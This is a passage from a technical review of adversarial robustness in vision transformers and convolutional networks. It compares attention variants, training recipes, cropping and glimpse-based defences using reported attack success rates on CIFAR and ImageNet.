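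One might expect a mechanism that cancels noise to cancel adversarial perturbations too. Takahashi and colleagues argue that it can amplify them. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the two maps with respect to the perturbation, and $\theta$ the angle between them. The gradient of the combined map is $g_1-\lambda g_2$, and expanding its squared length gives

$$\|g_1-\lambda g_2\|^2=\|g_1\|^2+\lambda^2\|g_2\|^2-2\lambda\,\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|\cos\theta .$$

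If the two gradients are equally long and $\lambda=0.8$, the combined gradient is $\sqrt{1.64-1.6\cos\theta}$ times as long as either one, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. This factor is 0.2 when the gradients point the same way, 1.28 when they are at right angles, and 1.8 when they point in opposite directions. The subtraction increases sensitivity unless the gradients are within about 66 degrees of each other.

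Takahashi and colleagues expect training to make the gradients point in opposing directions, because the subtraction sharpens the model's focus only if the two maps treat the same regions differently. In their single-layer models, the gradients mostly did. But the identity relates the combined map to one of its own branches, and a standard attention map trained in its place could be more or less sensitive than that branch. Comparing the combined map with standard attention therefore requires experiments.

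### Attacks on differential attention

Takahashi and colleagues trained small vision transformers with standard attention (ViT) and differential attention (DiffViT). With a single attention layer, DiffViT was easier to fool than ViT on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, both with faint changes to the whole image and with patches. Its vulnerability depended strongly on $\lambda$, which sets the strength of the subtraction. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1/255, PGD succeeded 40.7% of the time when $\lambda$ started at 0.5 and 85.0% when it started at 0.8, but 75.3% when it started at 0.85. Accuracy on clean images was similar for starting values of 0.5 and 0.8, at 86.1% and 87.0%.

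The difference between the two kinds of attention was smaller on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives the success rates of PGD attacks in percent.

| Attack | ViT | DiffViT |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, 0.5/255 | 18.7 | 23.6 |
| Whole image, 1/255 | 23.1 | 28.2 |
| Whole image, 2/255 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Whole image, 4/255 | 64.9 | 63.2 |
| Patch, 2 × 2 pixels | 15.0 | 18.3 |
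| Patch, 4 × 4 pixels | 40.7 | 45.6 |
| Patch, 8 × 8 pixels | 61.4 | 64.7 |

They also attacked DiffCLIP, a version of CLIP with differential attention, by making each image match its description less well. On COCO, DiffCLIP was easier to fool than CLIP at every perturbation budget and patch size. On ImageNet, it was only slightly easier to fool with changes to the whole image, and the two models hardly differed under patch attacks.

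On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1/255, attacks on DiffViT succeeded less often as its depth increased from one layer towards twelve, until it was harder to fool than a standard ViT. With a budget of 4/255, attacks on both models succeeded most of the time at any depth. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, needed larger changes to fool the model on every image as DiffViT got deeper.

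Takahashi and colleagues attribute this to noise cancellation that accumulates over the layers, and support it with two bounds. Standard attention can amplify a perturbation by a factor of at most $L$ per layer, and differential attention by at most $\alpha L'$, where $L'$ is larger than $L$ but cancellation reduces it by the factor $\alpha$. After $D$ layers, the bounds are $L^D$ and $(\alpha L')^D$. They conclude that differential attention is less robust than standard attention up to a certain depth and more robust beyond it. But if $L$ and $\alpha L'$ are the same at every layer, whichever bound is smaller after one layer stays smaller at every depth. The bounds can cross only if these factors change with depth, so the evidence for the depth effect is experimental.

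The experiments also show that local sensitivity can be a poor predictor of attack success. As DiffViT's depth increased, the average sensitivity of its attention layers, estimated by adding random noise to the image, rose, but attacks with the smallest budget became less successful.

All these attacks were standard (PGD, AutoAttack, and Carlini and Wagner's attack). They show that shallow DiffViTs are fragile, but an adaptive attack might still defeat the deep ones.

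### Keeping keys from winning by length

The dot product of a query and a key equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. A long key therefore gets a high score from every query that points even roughly in its direction. *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage by dividing each key by its length. It doesn't normalize the queries, so how sharply attention is concentrated can still vary from token to token.

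Suppose a query has length 4. The key of a token on the object has length 1 and points in the same direction as the query, while the key of a token under a patch has length 10 and points 60 degrees away. Ignoring the usual scaling constant, the dot products are 4 and 20, so the patch gets nearly all the attention. QUEST removes the effect of key length, so the scores become 4 and 2, and the object gets 88% of the attention. An attacker can still turn the patch's key towards the queries, but lengthening the key no longer helps.

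QUEST was mainly meant to stabilize training, which can fail when queries and keys keep growing. Govindarajan and colleagues also found that it spreads attention more evenly over an object. In a photograph of several macaws, the standard model relied on a few of the birds and named the wrong species when noise covered them, while the QUEST model still recognized the macaws. QUEST still has no finite Lipschitz constant, because a tiny change to a key of almost zero length can reverse the key's direction, so this kind of robustness must have another source.

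Elliptical attention, which Nielsen, Teo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Elliptical Attention*, changes how much each feature counts in the comparison between queries and keys. The score becomes

$$s=\frac{q^\top M k}{\sqrt d},$$

where $M$ is a diagonal matrix with one weight per feature. Each weight is the average change in that feature of the value vectors from the previous layer to the current one, divided by the largest such change so that no weight exceeds 1. Suppose there are two features with weights of 1 and 0.2. Leaving out the scaling, a query of (1, 2) gives the keys (2, 0) and (0, 3) scores of 2 and 6 under the ordinary dot product, but 2 and 1.2 under the elliptical one.

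Nielsen and colleagues prove that smaller weights lower a bound on how far noise can move the output. The bound assumes that the noise affects only a single query and that the keys, the values and $M$ stay fixed, but an attacker who changes the image changes all of them. Some of the benefit may also come simply from lower scores, which smooth attention much as a higher softmax temperature does.

### Results on ViT-Tiny

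Govindarajan and colleagues trained ViT-Tiny, a transformer with about 5.7 million parameters, on clean ImageNet images with each formula and with the two combined, then ran the attacks from Nielsen and colleagues' code. The one-step attack follows the gradient once. SPSA estimates gradients from the model's outputs on randomly changed images. The table gives accuracy in percent. The perturbation budget was 0.1 for SPSA and 1/255 for the other attacks.

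| Attention | No attack | One step | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.50 | 54.23 | 43.65 | 47.17 | 26.57 |
| QUEST | 73.33 | 56.90 | 45.26 | 50.70 | 27.29 |
| Elliptical | 71.53 | 55.96 | 46.30 | 57.96 | 27.35 |
| Elliptical and QUEST | 72.48 | 56.39 | 47.25 | 59.15 | 28.54 |

Every variant did better than standard attention under every attack, but the gains under AutoAttack were small. QUEST was 0.7 points more accurate than standard attention under AutoAttack and 0.8 points more accurate on clean images, so much of its advantage may come from being a slightly better classifier. Of the images each model classified correctly before the attack, it still classified 36.6% correctly under AutoAttack with standard attention, 37.2% with QUEST, 38.2% with elliptical attention and 39.4% with both.

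QUEST did better on the larger ViT-Small, raising accuracy under AutoAttack from 38.22% to 40.98% and clean accuracy by less, from 79.6% to 80.2%. In Nielsen and colleagues' own tests of ViT-Tiny, elliptical attention raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.08% to 27.45% without the loss of clean accuracy seen in the later comparison.

The larger gains appeared under weaker attacks. SPSA left more images correctly classified than PGD did in every row, even though its budget was about 25 times as large, so it must have missed many adversarial examples. PGD missed many too, since AutoAttack lowered accuracy by a further 17 to 19 points with the same budget. One reason may be PGD's step size, which Nielsen and colleagues give as 0.15. If that is on the same scale as the budget, each step was 38 times as large as the budget, a more extreme version of the flaw Li and colleagues found in tests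 of detectors.

A control experiment by Nielsen and colleagues casts some doubt on their explanation for the gains. They replaced the weights in $M$ with random numbers between 0 and 1. Under Square, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, this model kept 47.24% accuracy, almost the same as elliptical attention (47.25%) and well above standard attention (43.55%). Choosing the weights by relevance therefore made almost no difference against Square. It did help against the full AutoAttack, under which the random version kept only 26.33% accuracy, little more than standard attention.

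### Adaptive attacks and adversarial training

Neither Govindarajan and colleagues nor Nielsen and colleagues report an attack designed for their new attention formulas. Such a test is especially important for elliptical attention because its published pseudocode blocks gradients in the step that computes $M$. An attack that uses the same code therefore treats $M$ as fixed, even though the pixels affect it. An adaptive attack would let the gradient pass through $M$. For QUEST, an obvious attack to try is a patch that turns its key towards the average query, as Attention-Fool does with ordinary keys. Normalizing the keys should help most against patches that capture attention, but the published tests of QUEST include no adversarial patches.

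The gains were also measured on models trained without adversarial examples and, except for SPSA, at an attack budget of 1/255, an eighth of the common 8/255. Takahashi and colleagues trained DiffViT adversarially on CIFAR-10. Training with a budget of 1/255 cut the success rate of attacks at the same budget from 85.0% to 43.0%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 73.8%. They don't report results for a standard ViT trained the same way, so it is unknown whether differential attention remains at a disadvantage after adversarial training. It is also unknown whether QUEST and elliptical attention would keep their small advantages after such training.

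## Transformers and convolutional networks trained alike

Changing the attention formula raised accuracy under AutoAttack by less than three points. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) tested a bigger change by comparing a vision transformer with a similar network that uses convolutions instead of attention, both adversarially trained in the same way. Robust accuracy at the perturbation size used in training was 31.8% with attention and 31.7% with convolutions. Earlier comparisons had ranged from a tie to a large lead for transformers, mostly because the models differed in much more than attention.

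### Early comparisons between unequal models

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) made the early case that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. They ran AutoAttack on publicly available ImageNet classifiers that had no adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of these classifiers, with an attack budget of 0.001 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

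| Model | Parameters (millions) | Images beyond ImageNet | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 49 | 14 million | 77.6 | 48.1 |
| ViT-L | 304 | 14 million | 79.2 | 46.6 |
| DeiT-B, distilled | 87 | none | 81.8 | 42.7 |
| ResNet-50 variant | 25 | none | 77.6 | 13.2 |
| ResNet-50, extra data | 26 | 940 million | 81.2 | 8.1 |
| Swin-S | 50 | none | 81.8 | 7.9 |

This ViT-S has about twice as many parameters as the ResNet-50s. Extra data probably doesn't explain its lead, since DeiT-B did nearly as well without any and a ResNet-50 with far more data did worse. But the models also differed in augmentation, optimizer and training schedule. Shao and colleagues deliberately accepted these differences, arguing that a single training recipe could favour some models.

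Attention can't fully explain the ranking either. Swin-S, which uses attention, scored lower than the ordinary ResNet-50, and MLP-Mixer scored 34.5% without it. The ranking also depended on the attack. Under 40-step PGD, Swin-S looked much more robust than the ResNet-50, keeping 40.0% accuracy compared with 28.2%.

A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. At 0.01, or about 2.6/255, AutoAttack reduced every model's accuracy to 0.1% or less. The comparison therefore ranks models by how they respond to tiny changes, and none resisted the larger changes that researchers usually test.

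### High-frequency detail

Shao and colleagues attributed the transformers' greater robustness to less reliance on high-frequency detail, such as fine edges and textures that change over a few pixels. They tested this by computing a PGD perturbation, separating its frequencies and adding only the low or high ones to the image. With a perturbation budget of 0.01, adding the high frequencies reduced accuracy to 33.4% for ViT-B and 3.3% for the ResNet-50 variant. Accuracy with the low frequencies was 55.8% for ViT-B and 59.0% for the ResNet.

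Putting ResNet layers in front of ViT-B raised its accuracy on clean images from 75.7% to 84.0%, but lowered its accuracy under the high-frequency perturbation to 7.3%. Shao and colleagues suggest that such layers learn fine patterns that help with ordinary photographs but are easy to disturb. They filtered each perturbation after computing it, so the test shows which frequencies did the damage in an ordinary attack, but not how much damage an attack designed for low frequencies could do.

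Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, built an attack that could change an image's pixels or its frequencies directly. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position), and the attack could change the magnitudes or the phases. Changing the pixels worked best on ResNets, but changing the phases worked best on ViTs and Swin-B, mainly by disturbing low frequencies.

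When the attacks were strong enough to succeed often, transformers were at least as robust as ResNets to the pixel attack but more vulnerable to the other two attacks. These differences changed or disappeared when the distortion was very small. The models were again undefended and trained in different ways.

The phase attack's success also casts doubt on robustness rankings based on pixel attacks. Changing an image's phases also changes its pixels, so an ideal pixel attack would do at least as well with the same distortion. Kim and colleagues' pixel attack must therefore have missed some effective perturbations on transformers. Attacks developed on convolutional networks may make transformers look more robust than they are.

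Shao and colleagues also measured robustness in a way that doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. They put a denoiser in front of each classifier and took a vote over many noisy copies of the image, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Against any change up to an overall distance of 0.1, they could guarantee the correct label for 59.4% of images with ViT-S and 45.8% with ResNet-50. Much of this gap was present without an attack, when, with their denoisers, ViT-S classified 64.8% of noisy images correctly and ResNet-50 47.8%.

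### Matching a transformer with a ResNet

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained two models of similar size, DeiT-S with about 22 million parameters and ResNet-50 with about 25 million, on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. Their accuracies on clean images were 76.8% and 76.9%. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, accuracy fell to 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50, a much smaller gap than Shao and colleagues found in favor of transformers. With a budget of 4/255, both models fell to 0%.

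They then trained both models adversarially at 4/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Activation function | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

An activation function is a simple operation that a network applies to each number between layers. ResNets normally use ReLU, while transformers use GELU:

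$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x),\qquad \mathrm{GELU}(x)=x\,\Phi(x),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. As $x$ goes from −0.01 to 0.01, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while that of GELU rises only from 0.49 to 0.51. Adversarial training relies on gradients to find perturbations and to update the weights, and Bai and colleagues attribute the improvement to GELU's smoother slope.

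"Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?" concludes that convolutional networks can match transformers in adversarial robustness by adopting their training recipes, but a change to the network itself closed the gap. When ResNet-50 was trained adversarially, the transformer recipe's optimizer, AdamW, made training collapse, and the recipe's heavy data augmentation made it unstable. DeiT-S, a transformer, also failed at first with the heavy augmentation, keeping about 4% accuracy under a five-step attack. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%.

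The two tied models therefore each used a recipe that suited them. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with the ResNet's optimizer and light augmentation, its accuracy under 100-step PGD fell to 31.9%, about the same as ResNet-50 with ReLU and 8 points lower than ResNet-50 with GELU. Comparing models trained with the same recipe is unfair if the recipe suits only one of them.

Augmentation also affected robustness to patches. In an attack with four textured patches on models without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with two of DeiT's augmentations raised its accuracy to 52.4%. Most of the gain came from CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, so the model trains on images containing something like a patch.

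### Why a large benchmark disagreed

*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) compared 49 architectures, all trained for 100 epochs with the same basic augmentation. Transformers were more robust than convolutional networks to adversarial attacks but less robust to natural corruption. This seems to contradict Bai and colleagues, who found a tie, but the two papers mostly tested different things.

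Tang and colleagues ranked the architectures without adversarial training, and transformers led at small perturbation budgets such as 0.5/255. At the next budget, 2/255 for most attacks, ViT-B kept only 0.06% accuracy against the worst of several attacks. The transformer also led in Bai and colleagues' most similar experiment, which used ordinary training and a tiny budget. After adversarial training at 4/255, they found that ResNet-50 tied with DeiT-S only when the ResNet used GELU. With ReLU, it scored 9 points lower under AutoAttack. Tang and colleagues used standard ResNets, which have ReLU, so both papers found transformers ahead of ordinary ResNets.

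They didn't train all models identically either. They used AdamW for transformers, which can fail to train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and SGD for convolutional networks. Using AdamW for every model would have put ResNets at a disadvantage, since it usually made them less robust.

With the light augmentation, ViT-B also had 66.7% accuracy on clean images, while the much smaller ResNet-50 had 76.3%. A recipe better suited to ViT-B raised its clean accuracy to 75.1% but lowered its accuracy against the worst of the small-budget attacks from 22.3% to 18.7%. Some of the transformers' lead may therefore have come from a recipe that made them less accurate on clean images.

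The ranking also changed with the attack. DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt, a variant of ResNet, under PGD at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. ViT did better than ResNet under AutoAttack but worse under a one-step attack. Swin transformers behaved more like convolutional networks, perhaps because their attention covers only local windows.

### Replacing attention with convolutions

Singh and colleagues' comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of attention. Their isotropic ConvNeXt-S cuts an image into 16 × 16 pixel patches and passes them through a series of identical blocks, as ViT-S does, but its blocks use convolutions instead of attention to combine information from neighbouring patches. The networks are almost the same size, with 22.3 million parameters for the convolutional one and 22.1 million for ViT-S.

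Singh and colleagues trained the networks adversarially with a limit of 4/255 on the change to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then ran AutoAttack with that limit and with two others not used in training. The ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of squared changes at 2, so an attacker can change four of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture across their full range. The ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes at 75, which allows 75 such changes. Under either limit, the attacker can instead make much smaller changes to many more values.

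The table shows robust accuracy in percent after each successive improvement Singh and colleagues made to the training. Each cell lists the result with attention first, then with convolutions.

| Training | 4/255 per value | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 50 epochs | 31.8 / 31.7 | 35.5 / 20.8 | 15.1 / 4.0 |
| Starting from a classifier trained on clean images | 39.1 / 38.9 | 34.5 / 38.3 | 12.6 / 17.0 |
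| Heavy augmentation added | 39.2 / 38.5 | 37.3 / 36.5 | 16.2 / 17.7 |
| 300 epochs | 44.0 / 44.2 | 37.5 / 36.6 | 15.1 / 14.9 |

At the perturbation budget used in training, the two networks' scores never differed by more than 0.7 points, while better training raised both scores by more than 12 points. With basic training, attention seemed to help a lot against other kinds of perturbation. This advantage disappeared when adversarial training started from a good ordinary classifier, and the final differences were less than a point.

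The last three rows are slightly less controlled than the first because the starting classifiers came from different training runs. AutoAttack also doesn't target attention, so the near-tie may not hold for patches designed to capture attention. Still, the near-tie is good evidence that attention itself has little effect on a classifier's robustness to small changes spread over the image.

### The first layer

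A standard ViT turns each patch into a token in one step, without mixing information between patches. Singh and colleagues replaced this step with four small convolutional layers, each halving the grid's width and height. A 224-pixel image shrinks to 112, 56, 28 and then 14 positions on each side, giving the same 196 tokens. The change adds only about 0.7 million parameters to ViT-S.

They made the same change to the isotropic ConvNeXt and a similar one to ConvNeXt-T, an ordinary ConvNeXt that normally starts by cutting the image into 4 × 4 pixel patches. The table shows the change in robust accuracy, with all models trained for 300 epochs.

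| Model | 4/255 per value | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 44.0 → 48.1 | 37.5 → 50.4 | 15.1 → 26.7 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 44.2 → 45.9 | 36.6 → 49.2 | 14.9 → 27.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6 → 49.5 | 38.0 → 48.4 | 14.9 → 24.5 |

The new first layer mattered more than the choice between attention and convolutions in the rest of the network, especially against kinds of perturbation absent from training. With this layer, ViT-S was 2.2 points more robust than the isotropic ConvNeXt at the perturbation size used in training, but also 2.3 points more accurate on clean images.

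Singh and colleagues do not know why the convolutional layers help so much against unseen perturbations. The benefit was smaller in larger models. For ViT-B trained for 50 epochs, using them raised robust accuracy from 50.0% to 52.6% at the perturbation budget used in training but lowered it from 33.1% to 31.2% under the ℓ1 attack.

Convolutional first layers helped Singh and colleagues' adversarially trained models, whereas Shao and colleagues found that ResNet layers in front of a ViT made it more fragile. The difference may be due to adversarial training, which penalizes reliance on easily disturbed detail. Shao and colleagues' models had no such training, so the added layers could rely on that detail.

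Among Singh and colleagues' largest models, which one was more robust depended on the attack. At the attack budget used in training, ConvNeXt-B with the new first layer (88.8 million parameters) reached 56.3% accuracy, compared with 54.7% for a similar ViT-B (87.1 million). But ViT-B did better under the ℓ2 attack, with 56.3% compared with 49.4%, and under the ℓ1 attack, with 32.1% compared with 23.6%.

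In a retest of Bai and colleagues' two models, ResNet-50 and the transformer, DeiT-S, were again close at the trained budget, with 35.5% and 36.6%. DeiT-S was far more robust to the other perturbations, scoring 41.4% under ℓ2 and 21.8% under ℓ1, compared with ResNet-50's 18.2% and 3.9%. Attention probably isn't the main reason, because it mattered little in the better-trained isotropic models. The two models differ in many other ways, including how ResNet-50 shrinks the image from layer to layer.

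### Scores on ImageNet

The public ranking RobustBench runs AutoAttack at 4/255 on 5,000 ImageNet images. The table compares some of its convolutional and attention models by size. All had adversarial training on ImageNet. "New first layer" refers to Singh and colleagues' convolutional version of that layer.

| Model | Main operation | Parameters (millions) | Epochs of adversarial training | Robust accuracy (%) |
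|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | Attention in local windows | 196.5 | 300 | 59.56 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolution | 197.8 | 300 | 58.48 |
| Swin-B | Attention in local windows | 87.7 | 300 | 56.16 |
| ConvNeXt-B, new first layer | Convolution | 88.8 | 250 | 56.14 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolution | 88.6 | 300 | 55.82 |
| ViT-B, new first layer | Attention across the image | 87.1 | 250 | 54.66 |
| ConvNeXt-T, new first layer | Convolution | 28.6 | 300 | 49.46 |
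| ViT-S, new first layer | Attention across the image | 22.8 | 300 | 48.08 |

Models of similar size are within about 1.5 points of each other, and neither attention nor convolution is consistently better. Size makes a larger difference. Going from the smallest models to those with nearly 90 million parameters adds 5 to 8 points, and roughly doubling that size adds another 2 to 5. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) also calls the results of larger models such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L impressive, and notes that the heavy computation makes adversarial training hard to scale up. The highest score on RobustBench is 59.68%, from another Swin-L.

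*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists slightly higher scores for the same Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, 62.3% and 60.1%. Those scores come from a different sample of only 1,000 images, so they don't show that the models have improved. On the same sample, a ViT-B with 86.6 million parameters scored 49.7% and a ResNet-101 with 44.5 million scored 42.2%. The ResNet has an older design than the other three models and was trained on a shorter schedule with weaker augmentation.

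This robustness reduces accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's 30 ImageNet models with ordinary versions of the same or closely related architectures and found that the RobustBench models were 8.5 points less accurate on average. The 30 appear to include RobustBench's undefended ResNet-50, and leaving it out would raise the average gap to about 8.8 points.

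Reznik and colleagues found no clear advantage for either operation when they tested generated images instead of slightly altered photographs. They used an image generator to make images that two of their four classifiers confidently labeled differently, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Since the two classifiers always disagreed, their average agreement with people had to be about 50%. One architecture could still have matched people much more often than the others, but all four scored between 48.6% and 51.3%. The other participants' majority choice predicted each person's answer at least 85% of the time.

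## Looking at only part of the image as a defence

Singh and colleagues found that networks with attention and networks with convolutions were about equally robust, but both used the whole image. A system that uses only part of the image might be harder to fool. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, found that cropping attacked photographs to the main object raised accuracy from about 1% to around 80%. Neither they nor later researchers who built models that select part of the image tested this defence against an attack fully designed to overcome it. The best evidence that using only part of the image protects a system comes from defences that hide every part in turn, which can guarantee the right label whatever a small patch contains.

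### Cropping to the object

The human eye sees fine detail only in a small central area, the fovea, and moves to bring different parts of a scene into it. Luo and colleagues use "foveation" for any step that selects a region of the image, discards the rest and resizes the region to the network's usual input size.

Their argument starts from the observation that a network responds almost linearly to small changes on an object it recognizes. If $w$ stands for the weights of this linear response, $x$ for the clean image, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $T$ for the crop, the score of the right class after cropping is roughly

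$$w^\top T(x)+w^\top T(\delta).$$

The first term should stay high, because the network learned from objects at many positions and sizes. The second should shrink, because the attack matched the perturbation to the network pixel by pixel, and training doesn't make the network respond the same way when the perturbation is shifted or enlarged.

Luo and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers with the smallest perturbations they could find that pushed the correct label out of the top five predictions. The table gives top-five accuracy in percent.

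| Network | No attack | Attack | Attack, cropped to the true box | Attack, crops chosen by saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.4 | 0.5 | 78.0 | 70.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 87.4 | 1.0 | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| VGG | 85.4 | 0.6 | 82.6 | 81.6 |

People drew the true boxes, so the attacker could not influence them. The last column averages three crops chosen by a saliency model, which estimates where people would look. Luo and colleagues found that the perturbations hardly affected this model, but they had not computed the perturbations to fool it.

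The smallest successful perturbation is easy to defeat because it only just produces a wrong answer, so weakening it slightly can restore the right one. When every perturbation had the same size (an average change of 5.3 on the 0 to 255 scale), cropping to the true bounding box raised accuracy from 12–16% to 52–60%. Accuracy on the same crops of clean images was 82–91%.

Discarding the background seems to account for little of the benefit. The part of the perturbation inside the object's box did about as much damage as the whole, while the part outside did far less. The crop must have helped mainly by moving and enlarging the perturbation on the object, much as an imprecise box can shift a printed sticker.

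### An attacker who knows the crop

Luo and colleagues also computed perturbations directly on the cropped images. Accuracy fell from 82–91% to 2–3%, so a crop that the attacker can predict gives almost no protection. When they then shifted the crop to include some background, accuracy recovered to 77–83%. They concluded that a defender can always switch to a crop the attacker did not use.

An attacker can prepare for a shifted crop by averaging the gradient over many possible crops, as Athalye and colleagues later did against random transformations. Luo and colleagues did not try this attack, so the recovery after a shift only measures how badly a perturbation made for one crop transfers to another. Gradient masking is not the main concern, since gradients pass through a crop and the attack on a known crop worked.

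### A model that takes several glimpses

In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2020), Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues built the selection into the classifier and trained it adversarially. A modified ResNet-152 processes the whole image once and produces a grid of 28 × 28 locations, finer than the usual 7 × 7. Each location has a key, a value and a code for its position. An LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step, then produces four queries. Each query yields a softmax attention map over the grid and an average of the values weighted by that map.

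The four averages go back into the LSTM, which updates its memory and produces the next four queries. After 2, 4, 8 or 16 of these glimpses, the model predicts a label. The first glimpse uses the same queries for every image, because the LSTM has not yet received anything from the image. Unlike a crop, a glimpse does not fully exclude any region.

During training, Zoran and colleagues attacked the models with 10 steps of PGD, targeting a random wrong label each time with a budget of 16/255. They trained two stronger models with 30 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent under the same kind of attack with more or fewer steps.

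| Model | No attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 70.7 | 53.5 | 36.9 | 29.5 |
| 2 glimpses | 72.3 | 55.1 | 40.1 | 34.0 |
| 4 glimpses | 72.5 | 56.8 | 42.5 | 38.0 |
| 8 glimpses | 72.1 | 56.0 | 42.6 | 38.5 |
| 16 glimpses | 72.5 | 57.5 | 44.2 | 38.7 |
| ResNet-152, 30-step training | 63.6 | 53.3 | 39.6 | 36.2 |
| 16 glimpses, 30-step training | 64.6 | 55.1 | 47.2 | 46.1 |

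Zoran and colleagues describe a "computational race" in which more glimpses counter a longer attack. Under the longest attack, going from two glimpses to four added 4 points, but going from four to 16 added less than one. These gains are fairly easy to interpret because the number of glimpses does not change the number of parameters. The gap to ResNet-152 is harder to interpret because the finer grid and extra computation may also have helped.

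Random targets make the attacker's task harder, since most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes look nothing like the right one. When the attacker could aim for any wrong label, 200 steps of PGD at 16/255 reduced the strongest glimpse model to 9.8% accuracy and ResNet-152 to 6.3%. At 4/255 they scored 46.8% and 39.7%, but a network without glimpses, trained to respond more linearly, scored 47.0%.

Zoran and colleagues checked for gradient masking. An attack that used no gradients did less damage than PGD, and the loss changed smoothly around the images they plotted, so severe masking is unlikely. However, they acknowledge that PGD may not be the best attack on a sequential model, and they did not test an attack aimed at the attention maps. Lovisotto and colleagues later showed that softmax can hide much of the gradient through attention, so an attack on the scores before softmax might lower these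 figures.

### What the successful perturbations looked like

Some perturbations that fooled the glimpse models contained a large, coherent picture of the target class, whereas those that fooled the ResNet contained at most scattered local features of it. A beaver's head appeared on a wallet, a locomotive in a photograph of a volcano and a camel's head in the bark of a tree. Such pictures were more common when the model was partway through training. Zoran and colleagues suggest that they appear because attention spreads the attack's gradients across the whole image.

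In one photograph of a bird, the attack made some background branches look slightly like a bloodhound. Several of the attention maps moved from the bird to the branches, and the model classified the image as a bloodhound. So attacks can target attention even in a model that is more robust overall than a similar one without attention. One photograph cannot show how often attacks work this way.

### Attention modules added to a classifier

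In a simpler experiment, *Impact of Attention on Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Agrawal, Sonbhadra and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-50 with a version that had added attention modules, which give more weight to some feature channels and locations than to others. Neither version had adversarial training.

Under a one-step attack with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the modules lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 13.6% to 0.4%. They also lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, from 42.4% to 17.6%, but raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 13.4% to 19.3%. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that attention may help when there are many classes, but three datasets are too few to establish this.

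The advantage on CIFAR-100 also shrank as the attack continued. With a much larger budget, the network with modules kept 12.6% accuracy after five steps of PGD but only 2.8% after 20, and its accuracy was still falling. Adversarial images computed on the plain ResNet-50 fooled the network with modules almost as often, leaving 6.8% accuracy after 20 steps. A white-box attack should do much better than a transfer attack, so gradient masking may explain part of the result. Agrawal and colleagues did not try an adaptive attack.

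### Training a network to keep its activation map

In *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation*, Wu, Sang and colleagues (2018) used "attention" in a different sense, to mean activation maps that estimate how much each region of an image contributed to a network's answer. They computed these maps for ordinary convolutional networks, attacked 38,245 ImageNet photographs, and compared the ten most important of each map's 64 cells before and after the attack. The average overlap was 0.68 when the attack failed and 0.49 when it succeeded. The map thus tended to move more when the attack succeeded, but the wrong answer could have caused the change, since the map depends on the answer it explains.

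The defence by Wu and colleagues adds two terms to the loss in adversarial training. One penalizes differences between the maps of the clean and attacked images. The other hides the most important region and rewards the network for changing its output, which encourages the map to cover everything the answer depends on. In the first version, they trained the network on attacks of one or two steps. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 76.6% against a one-step attack but only 0.4% against PGD with 20 steps.

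A revised version, *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation* (2022), uses PGD in training. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the added terms raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 44.7% to 48.5%. On ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, they raised it from 0.0% to 1.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 55.4% to 46.5%. The same ImageNet model kept 18.1% accuracy under another attack, but this doesn't show robustness, because PGD fooled it on nearly every image within the same budget.

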